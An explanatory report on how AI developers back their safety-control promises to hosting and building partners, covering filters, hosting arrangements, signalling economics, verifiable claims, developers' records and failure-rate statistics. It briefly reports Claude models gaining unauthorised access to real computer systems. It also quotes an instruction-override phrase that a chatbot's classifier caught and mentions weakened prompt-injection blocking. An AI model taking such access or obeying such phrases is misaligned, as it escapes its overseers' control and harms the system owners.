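# How AI developers make their promises about safety controls credible to the partners who rely on them

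## Who promises what to whom

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large models and supply them to other organisations, which build them into products and services. A cloud company rents out access to a model by the request, a software firm builds the model into an application for therapists or lawyers, and a hospital or government department buys the application. Hardly any of these buyers could have trained the model, and most of them cannot inspect it. They are therefore mostly taking the developer's word when it tells them that the model will not help someone poison people, or that nobody will read their patients' notes.

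A developer is a company that trains a model. A downstream partner is an organisation that hosts, builds on or uses a model it did not train, and that bears consequences if the model's controls fail. A safety control is any measure meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse of a model. An assurance is a developer's statement to a partner that a control has some property, together with any backing for the statement, such as a test result, an auditor's report or a contract clause. A statement with no backing still counts as an assurance.

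### The kinds of control

Refusal training happens before any partner gets access to the model. The developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Every copy of the weights includes this change, though fine-tuning (further training on a partner's own data) can weaken its effect.

Filters are separate models, usually much smaller, that classify a model's inputs or outputs and block text that scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, give filters more to scan. Microsoft offers filtering of the user's input, the agent's proposed tool calls, the tools' responses, and the final output. A filter can also send a prompt to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released its model Claude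 Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) said that Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, at the lower price.

Usage monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it will miss the pattern. Monitoring across requests requires stored data, which many partners do not want anyone to keep.

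Access limits determine who can use a model. AWS describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the limits on those sensitive subjects, and Anthropic offers it only to a small group of vetted customers. Finally, containment restricts which networks, files and passwords an agent can reach. It became pressing in July 2026, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

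### One request through the chain

Suppose a doctor clicks a button in a software firm's product to draft a discharge summary, the report of a patient's stay in hospital. The product calls an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This chain is a composite, but each link has a documented counterpart.

The hospital's own controls apply first. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes an academic children's hospital where staff sign in to such a system with their institutional credentials, the models are reachable only from the hospital's private network, and the hospital keeps an encrypted log of every conversation. The hospital operates these controls itself and can read everything the doctor typed. A Business Associate Agreement with Microsoft, the contract that US health-privacy law requires before an outside company handles patient data, covers the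 data that leaves the hospital.

The software firm is the next party, and it can add its own controls. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes how Woebot, which makes a mental-health chatbot, checked both the input and the output of a language model. A small classifier identified off-topic messages (gibberish, or commands such as "forget your previous instructions") and steered users back to the conversation. Other checks reviewed the model's output before the user saw it. A firm can also use committees as controls. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* reports that a group of clinicians, lawyers and engineers at Talkspace, an online-therapy company, reviewed a note-writing feature built on Azure at the design stage. A user's request passes through the firm's software in readable form, so the firm can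 see it too.

On Azure, Microsoft's filters screen prompts and outputs for hate, violence and sexual content, with a medium severity threshold by default. According to Microsoft's data-privacy terms, its abuse monitoring also uses algorithms to look for signs of recurring misuse, and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review. Other AI models do most of the reviewing. Authorised Microsoft employees do some of it, and they can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

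The text then reaches the model, where the innermost control is the refusal training that OpenAI did long before. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs on this service are not available to OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot see how that training handles this request. The hospital sees the whole conversation but almost nothing of the controls. If a harmful answer comes back, the hospital cannot tell from the answer whether someone had switched a filter off, a threshold was too loose or the training failed. What it believes about the controls comes through the firm, which gets its information from Microsoft, which gets part of it from OpenAI.

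### Who does the work under different hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who runs filters and monitoring | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Developer | Developer; the partner adjusts some settings | Prompts and outputs, within its retention terms |
| A cloud company runs the model (OpenAI models on Azure) | Microsoft | Microsoft; the partner adjusts thresholds | No prompts or outputs |
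| The developer runs the model inside a cloud (Claude on Azure) | Anthropic | Anthropic, at least in part | Prompts and outputs; staff may review flagged ones |
| The partner holds the weights | Partner | Partner, if anyone | Nothing |

The two middle rows are easy to confuse because both are called cloud hosting. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers reach many developers' models, normally follows the pattern of OpenAI on Azure. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so the developer gets neither logs nor prompts. Claude on Azure works differently. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes the model as hosted on Azure but states that Anthropic operates the inference (running the model on a request) and is the data processor. InfoQ (2026),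 a trade publication for software engineers, reported that automatic safeguards there can flag content and send it outside Azure to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. It quoted a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, will not allow Anthropic's models through this route because of such data arrangements.

Data retention rules can differ by model even within one cloud. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models, with an exception for the open-weight gpt-oss models. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic, flagged or not. A partner that wants to know whether its cloud company retains its data therefore has to ask about each model it uses.

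A partner that downloads a model's weights gets its refusal training but few other safety controls. The partner has filters and monitoring only if it installs them. The developer also loses its last resort, because after an open release it effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build on the weights, as the nonprofit Partnership on AI notes in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*.

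### Five promises that sound like one

A developer might tell a partner, "Our models come with industry-leading safeguards." That sentence can contain at least five separate promises, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The weakest promise is that a control exists, as in "Our models have built-in protections against severe harms." Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* makes nearly this claim about the Gemini models, adding that these protections are always active and that nobody can modify or disable them. Technical documentation or a single blocked request is evidence that a control exists, but neither shows how often it misses something it should block.

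A promise that a control works needs a number, such as "The filter blocks 98% of harmful medical questions and wrongly blocks 1.3% of harmless ones." The evidence for such a promise is a test that counts both kinds of error on a described set of cases. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports such a test of two guard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, against 1.3% for ShieldGemma. A vendor who quoted only the first figure would hide this difference. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions fall back to the weaker model. That figure measures how often the control is triggered. The failure rate is the share of cases under stated test conditions in which a control does not do what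 it is meant to do, and it cannot be worked out from how often the control is triggered.

A developer may also promise that the control is active in this partner's deployment: "The filter is on, for inputs and outputs, in your account." A partner should want to see its own account's settings and the results of test requests sent through its own connection, because an available filter may not be active. Besides its fixed protections, Google offers Gemini customers adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but Google's *Safety settings* lists their default as Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A firm that read about these filters but never changed the settings would have none of them. On Azure, a guardrail that a customer assigns to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. If a customer sets strict violence filtering on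 the model and then gives the agent a guardrail that doesn't check tool calls, the agent's tool calls are not checked for violence.

Microsoft customers with approval to switch off data storage for abuse monitoring can check whether it is off by reading a value called "ContentLogging" in their account, which appears as "false" when it is. This is better than a written assurance, but customers still rely on Microsoft's own software to report what the company does.

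"We will keep this control as it is, or give you 30 days' notice" is a promise about the future, so no test run today can show whether it will be kept. Partners need other evidence, such as fixed model versions, a public log of changes, a contract clause with a penalty, or the company's record. Fable 5's launch shows how such a promise can come into doubt without anyone clearly breaking it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts to every model on Bedrock had previously stayed inside AWS, and that many companies' lawyers had approved the service because of that guarantee. To use the new model, customers had to let their data leave AWS and let Anthropic retain it for 30 days, with human review. The setting went live the same minute as the model, with no advance notice to customers' security teams. One commenter with health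 data asked whether an existing agreement with AWS was still enough now that Anthropic would also hold the prompts.

Forrester describes the requirement as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, while AWS stresses in its *Data retention* page that nothing changed for models released before Fable 5. They can both be right, because customers lost the guarantee for the newest model only if they had understood it to cover Bedrock as a whole rather than particular models. By 2 September the terms had changed again. According to Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the successor model required retention and review by AWS, with no sharing with Anthropic.

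The last promise is that the developer will not use its access to a partner's data or systems against the partner. Anthropic makes a version of this promise when it writes that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. Outsiders can hardly verify that. Removing the access can help, as with the Bedrock accounts that developers cannot enter, although the partner then relies on AWS's description of how it set them up. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to roll out from late 2026, are a compromise. The customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee needs to read the data, but Anthropic's software still does, so the promise is reduced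 to a claim about what that software does with the data.

This last promise is also in tension with the promise that controls work. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. If Anthropic is right that detecting sophisticated misuse requires stored data, those customers have better privacy but weaker monitoring.

### Why the developer's test may not cover the partner's use

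Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs five hospitals in northwest London, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could draft discharge summaries. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, set up the model on Azure inside the trust's secure data environment and gave it notes from real hospital stays. The default filter blocked some prompts because it classified their language as violent. Hospital notes record injuries, and a classifier built for general use is presumably poor at separating a surgeon's description of a wound from a threat. The team had to put a custom filter configuration on the trust's connections before continuing.

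The filter worked as designed, but on text its designers had probably not had in mind. The episode undercuts an assurance about the filter in two ways. Error rates from general text did not predict what would happen on a ward, and once the trust had its own configuration, figures for the default filter no longer described the one it used. Somebody would have to test the new configuration on clinical notes to know how often it fails. The problem is easy to overlook when it affects few notes. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Azure's filter left 3 of 200 emergency-department notes without a usable response, and the researchers excluded those three.

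Safety engineers have long insisted on testing in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it needs limits on the force it can apply to frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near. The paper calls this analysis of a particular use "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" work of AI developers, who mostly examine what a model can do without reference to any particular use. In their experience with electric motors, McDermid, Jia and Habli found it harder to analyse a component for every possible use than to analyse one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

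Two American nonprofits, CDT and Data & Society, made the same point to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and gave two reasons why a developer's assessment often fails to predict the risks of a finished application. First, the assessment may measure something irrelevant to the application. A model's tendency to flatter its users could be a fair proxy for manipulation in a political chatbot, but it means little in an app that sets reminders. Second, partners adapt models in ways that bypass the developer's safeguards, sometimes without intending to. The two groups asked developers to tell partners how uncertain it is that the published results carry over. They did not ask developers to test every use, which would be infeasible.

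## Why a partner believes or doubts a promise

A hospital that buys a discharge-summary tool can judge within a week how fast it is and whether the doctors like its drafts. The safety controls are harder to judge, and the developer knows far more about them than the hospital does. Economists have studied this kind of gap since at least *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about used cars.

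In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average. In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But if the price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, and a buyer who knows this will pay at most 0.75. At that price, owners of cars worth more than 0.75 withdraw them too, and the same thing happens at every lower price until no cars are sold.

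Partners can see much of what they are buying when they buy an AI model, which keeps the market from collapsing, but they may not be able to see how strong its safety controls are. These controls take staff and testing time, and filters wrongly block some harmless requests. If partners can't tell strong controls from weak ones, they will pay the same for both, and a developer that spends more on controls earns nothing extra.

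Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence qualities" for properties that a buyer has to take on trust even after using the product. For example, a patient whose surgeon removes an appendix usually cannot tell afterwards whether the operation was necessary. The effectiveness of most safety controls is also a credence quality. A hospital whose doctors never ask for help with a poison cannot tell from using a filter whether it blocks every such request or misses one in twenty.

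Partners can easily tell when a filter wrongly blocks text. The team at Imperial College Healthcare quickly noticed that Azure's filter was rejecting hospital notes, but they would have found it harder to notice if it had let something dangerous through. Partners will therefore complain much more about wrongly blocked text than about dangerous text that gets through, which gives a developer that listens to its customers a reason to loosen its filters.

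### How far a statement or a check should move a partner

Suppose a partner thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's controls are sound, and the developer then announces that they are. A developer with unsound controls would announce the same thing, so the partner should stay at 50%.

A check helps if sound and unsound developers pass it at different rates. Say that sound developers pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 20%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the partner's new estimate after a pass:

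$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 0.83$$

If unsound developers pass 80% of the time instead, the same calculation gives only about 54%. The two checks differ only in how often they catch an unsound developer, and an announcement that a model "passed" rarely includes that number.

A partner would need about nine passes on the lenient check to learn as much as from one pass on the strict one. Those nine checks would also have to be independent, because nine tests that miss the same problems provide little more evidence than one.

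Selective reporting can weaken even the strict check. Suppose a developer runs the check five times, with independent results, and tells partners only that it passed. An unsound developer will pass at least one of the five attempts about 67% of the time, and a sound one almost always will. A partner who knows about all five attempts should be about 60% confident that the developer is sound, while a partner who doesn't will wrongly be 83% confident. So it matters a good deal whether the developer had to commit to publishing the result before knowing it.

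### Signals that a weak developer would not copy

An unsound developer might fail a check, or it might never agree to one because agreeing would cost too much. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models the second possibility. Employers in the model can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker, who finds studying harder, 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker will spend 0.75 on education to gain 1, but an unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so only productive workers get the education. Employers can then tell the two apart, even though education in this model teaches nothing useful.

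The same condition applies to developers. Let $G$ be what a developer gains if partners believe its controls are sound. A signal separates strong developers from weak ones if

$$c_{\text{strong}} < G < c_{\text{weak}}$$

where $c$ is what the signal costs each of them. A costly signal, in this sense, is an act or commitment that a developer with weak controls would find too expensive to copy.

In an invented example, a bank offers a contract worth $3 million in profit, on condition that its security team may attack the model for a month before the bank signs. A developer with strong controls loses perhaps $200,000 in staff time. A developer with weak controls would have to spend $5 million on repairs before it dared to let the team in, so it declines. A $2 million conference on AI safety, by contrast, costs both developers the same, and if it would win the contract, both will hold it. Spending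 a lot of money is therefore not enough to make a signal informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how difficult it is to send a signal successfully without doing the thing it stands for.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They use four kinds of cost from research on how states make threats and promises believable. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek derived the full set by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

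| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it can recover some of the cost over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

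These signals have different weaknesses for a downstream partner. A developer that has already paid for a testing laboratory has shown that it can afford one, but it may not use it much. Installment costs continue over time, but the developer may stop paying them, and Quek points out that such a signal may need the support of a tied-hands commitment, which a contract could provide. Tied-hands commitments and warranties both depend on somebody noticing the breach. A warranty should cost a weak developer more because its controls fail more often, but if the buyer never sees the failures, as in the kind Darby and Karni described, the developer may not have to pay very often.

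Quek also ran experiments on which signals people find credible. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs improved credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs improved it even when they were low. Quek studies international relations, so these results are at most a hint about how a hospital's procurement office would react.

The brief also has a case study of private companies and their language models, which includes Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similar product. The brief classes this delay as an installment cost. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale in April 2026. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's DGI, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release publicly because of the model's skill at hacking, and gave access only to selected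 technology partners.

Holding back a model presumably costs revenue, so it is some evidence that the company will give up money for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company's controls work, because a developer that doubted its filters would have more reason to hold back a dangerous model than one that trusted them. Holding back a model also advertises it by making it seem impressive.

A signal that separates strong developers from weak ones today may not do so later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. The paper is about whether the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but commercial promises face similar problems. In a power shift, the sender's gain from breaking its word grows until it exceeds the penalty. Damage to its reputation that would have been serious for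 a small company may seem minor once a single model brings in billions. In a type shift, the sender changes because other people take over or the same people come to want something else. A developer might be sincere when it signs a five-year agreement with a health service and have a different board in year three.

Patell and Guest's alternative to costly signals is a "foreclosure guarantee", an act that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. The Amazon Bedrock accounts that developers cannot enter are a modest example, because a partner using Bedrock does not have to trust the developer's intentions toward the partner's prompts.

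### Claims that somebody can check

A developer with strong controls may have no good way to prove that it has them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with 59 authors from companies, universities and policy institutes, starts from this problem. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether an organisation was following its own. The report compares this with air travel, where people rely on the laws, technologies and institutions around a plane rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

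The report proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. An example is "On 3 March the filter on your connection blocked 480 of the 500 requests in this published set." "Our safeguards are industry-leading" does not qualify, because it is hard to say what would show it to be false. The definition requires only that evidence could make a claim more or less likely, not that it could establish the claim with certainty.

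Brundage and colleagues recommend ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, in three groups:

- Four concern institutions: audits by third parties, exercises in which a "red team" attacks the system, payments to outsiders who report flaws, and sharing of incidents.
- Three concern software: audit trails that record how a system was built and used, research on interpreting models, and machine-learning methods that protect private data.
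- Three concern hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing resources for academics who want to check what companies claim.

Each mechanism suits only some promises. Secure hardware can support a claim about who could have read a partner's prompts, while a red team can test whether the model refuses to describe a poison. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some important claims cannot be verified, and that developers need pressure from governments and standards bodies as well as better tools.

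When the report came out, OpenAI, where Brundage and some of the other authors worked, wrote that it would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms. It did not say which ones or by when, so the claim is difficult to falsify under the report's definition.

Brundage returned to the problem in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay he wrote before the US election of November 2024. He wants citizens, competitors and foreign governments, as well as commercial partners, to be able to see that a developer is no serious danger to them. Part of his standard applies directly to partners. A developer's statements about testing and restrictions on use should be complete as well as accurate, and outsiders should see signs of any change in its intentions early enough to act.

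He gives two reasons why this is hard. The same general-purpose model can do harm in one place and good in another, so inspecting the model does not show how people will use it. And the evidence that would reassure an outsider may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. For example, a developer that publishes exactly how its filter works helps both its partners and the people trying to get around the filter.

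Brundage suggests several ways to ease the second difficulty. A neutral auditor can look at confidential evidence and report only the conclusion, though auditors may not be neutral. The law can require every developer to share the same information, so that none loses by going first. Two parties can also disclose a little at a time, each continuing only if the other does.

Brundage's most unusual proposal is a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a laboratory deceptively chose which model to show its auditors. In Spence's terms, these rewards make it riskier to fake a signal but not to send an honest one, because a developer that tells the truth has little to fear from its own staff. Brundage warns that a poorly designed system could encourage people to leak secrets or even to create the wrongdoing they report.

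### What a developer's record shows

A partner's starting confidence, which was 50% in the earlier example, can depend on the developer's record. If a partner starts at 20% because the developer has let people down before, a pass on the strict check will raise its confidence to only 54%. Two groups have tried to quantify the record of AI developers.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, beginning in July 2023. They broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

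The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights against theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

These scores don't show the share of promises kept. A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. For weight security, companies even have a decent reason not to publish evidence. High scores can also mislead. Watermarking of audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

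Individual indicators can be more useful to a partner than the totals. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps sales. OpenAI ranked first but missed the points for reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses, two things a hospital would want to know before most of the others.

While Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of conduct, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at what companies had committed to do. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others had made the same promise but had not published a framework. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such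 as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that the standard was demanding but that most companies could have done much better without devising new provisions. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write one of the documents, from the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

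OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they measure different things. The 83% measures whether the company has published evidence about some rather vague promises, and the 33% measures whether its policy is specific enough for anyone to catch it breaking a promise. Neither measures how often a filter fails. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies with detailed documents and poor follow-through. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and test results) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

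In 2023 Google committed to publishing reports for all significant new model releases, and in March 2025 the newsletter Transformer reported that the company had broken this commitment. CDT's *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025) cite the case to argue that voluntary commitments are inherently unstable because companies' incentives change. CDT adds that the temptation to break them grows as models improve. When a model can earn more, each week spent delaying its release for a report loses the company more revenue, which is a commercial form of the power-shift problem.

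The clearest recent case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that the company cited competition and the absence of federal regulation. Anthropic said it remained committed to industry-leading safety standards, and it published a new safety roadmap with the replacement policy.

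The technology newsletter TBPN Digest was unimpressed, pointing out that Anthropic had stressed safety when it was far from the frontier, then loosened its constraints once it was competing directly with OpenAI and Google. It also found it awkward that Anthropic had argued for federal rules but weakened its own when those rules did not arrive.

The change has a reasonable defence. If one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the pause may achieve little except to put less careful companies in the lead. Someone who believes this has good reason to want rules for everybody and to refuse to stop alone. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the pledge. If the pledge always depended on what competitors did, partners who took it as unconditional believed a stronger promise than Anthropic could keep. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that several frameworks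 measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let them all weaken together.

Anthropic's pledge was about developing new models, so dropping it did not switch off a filter in anyone's account. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, which is better than ignoring the old one. But the pledge was a clear example of tying hands, from the company whose framework scored highest of the twelve, and Anthropic dropped it in the situation it was meant for. Partners would be sensible to give less weight to any developer's promise if the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. They might reasonably trust Anthropic as much as before on a contractual promise that it would lose money by breaking.

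### Being believed and deserving belief

A label or certificate can make people trust an AI system more. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* through 12 interviews and a nationally representative survey of 302 people. A label increased participants' trust and willingness to use an AI system, and the effect was greater in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than doubts about the model's performance.

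The participants were members of the public judging scenarios, so a bank's risk department might well react differently. The study also measures only whether people believe a label, and their trust would have increased just as much if the label had meant nothing.

Spence's condition failed for TRUSTe, the best-known website privacy seal of its time. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites that displayed its seal, so dubious sites could get one almost as easily as other sites, and they had more to gain from it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011), which well predates the current AI industry, compared certified sites with data on which sites were actually safe. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones, so a visitor who understood this should have trusted a site less if it displayed the seal.

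Brundage and colleagues define trust as confidence, based on evidence, in another party's claims. They call a developer trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough evidence for that confidence. They add that this is only one part of deserving trust, and that a developer's values and the help available to people harmed by its systems also matter.

Even honest evidence can leave a partner with the wrong impression. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card reports several ways in which safety had become worse, but gives them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in text that the model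 reads. The model's handling of self-harm risks had also become worse. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the pattern as common to leading developers.

A developer deserves credit for publishing a bad result, since one that wanted only to look good would have left it out. But a firm that builds a mental-health chatbot would have to read well past the headline to find the result on self-harm.

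## Measuring how often a safety control fails

To measure a failure rate, a tester defines a failure, chooses the cases, runs them through the control, counts the failures, and estimates how much the count could vary by chance. Only the last step involves mathematics, but the first two can change the measured rate much more.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid outsiders to attack the filters, and counted an answer as a failure if it held at least half as much harmful detail as a model without safeguards would give. A partner who thinks a quarter is too much would get a higher failure rate from the same answers. One participant seemed at first to have beaten the system on every question, because a programming error let up to 128 tokens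 (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the deployment rather than the filter and did not count this result. Excluding it is fair for judging the filter, but a hospital would have to count it, because its users would have received the text.

The choice of cases can matter even more. When the same team ran a random sample of the participants' prompts against a model with refusal training and no filters, about 14% got a harmful answer. On a second set of prompts, a slightly newer model with refusal training gave harmful answers to 86%. The grading rules differed a little, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the team had removed from the second set every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model with no safety training. Such a model had given harmful answers to only about 16% of the first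 set, so the 14% rate shows almost no benefit from refusal training.

If a filter misses 20 of 500 harmful requests, its measured failure rate is 4%. Another 500 requests of the same kind would give a slightly different count, so the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%.

### What a test with no failures can support

A test without a single failure has an interval too. Let $p$ be the true failure rate and $n$ the number of independent cases. The chance that the control handles all of them correctly is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a control with failure rate $p$ would rarely have produced such a clean result, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than $p$. Taking logarithms (and turning the inequality round, because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative) gives the number of cases this requires:

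$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A tester needs 299 cases without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 299,572 to claim a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the control fails once during the larger test, the tester needs about 474,000 cases in total to make the same claim.

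Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is a false or misleading output from a generative model. Both thresholds equal 1 in 100,000, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know whether these were one measurement or two.

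At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time so that its software could summarise each patient's condition and treatment, according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General. In September 2024 the office announced a settlement with the company that carried no financial penalty. The office alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that its rate was correct and that the office's press release misrepresented the agreement. The office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so it is hard for an outsider to judge who was right.

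The dispute was about the accuracy of summaries, not a control against misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to both. It is the closest public example of a supplier having to answer for its claim of a very low failure rate.

Pieces had plenty of cases to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow up to 54 severe errors. But checking summaries by hand is slow. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries will take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces selected summaries at random, used a second AI system to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent the flagged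 ones to a physician.

This is a sensible way to save doctors' time, but an error that the second system misses never reaches the physician and so isn't counted. If the second system catches 60% of severe errors, the company needs 500,000 clean summaries rather than 300,000 to support its claim, and somebody has to measure the 60% separately. A hospital would also want to know whether the rate counts errors before or after the physician corrects them.

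According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), the settlement let Pieces either disclose what each advertised metric means and how it is calculated, or retain an independent auditor. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the auditor's job as substantiating the claim. A hospital could use the disclosed information to do the calculations above itself. An audit would spare it that work but require it to trust the auditor too. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that the industry has no standard way to classify the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. If so, each vendor decides what counts as "severe", and a rate is nearly useless unless the vendor also provides its definition.

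### Why more testing does not solve the problem

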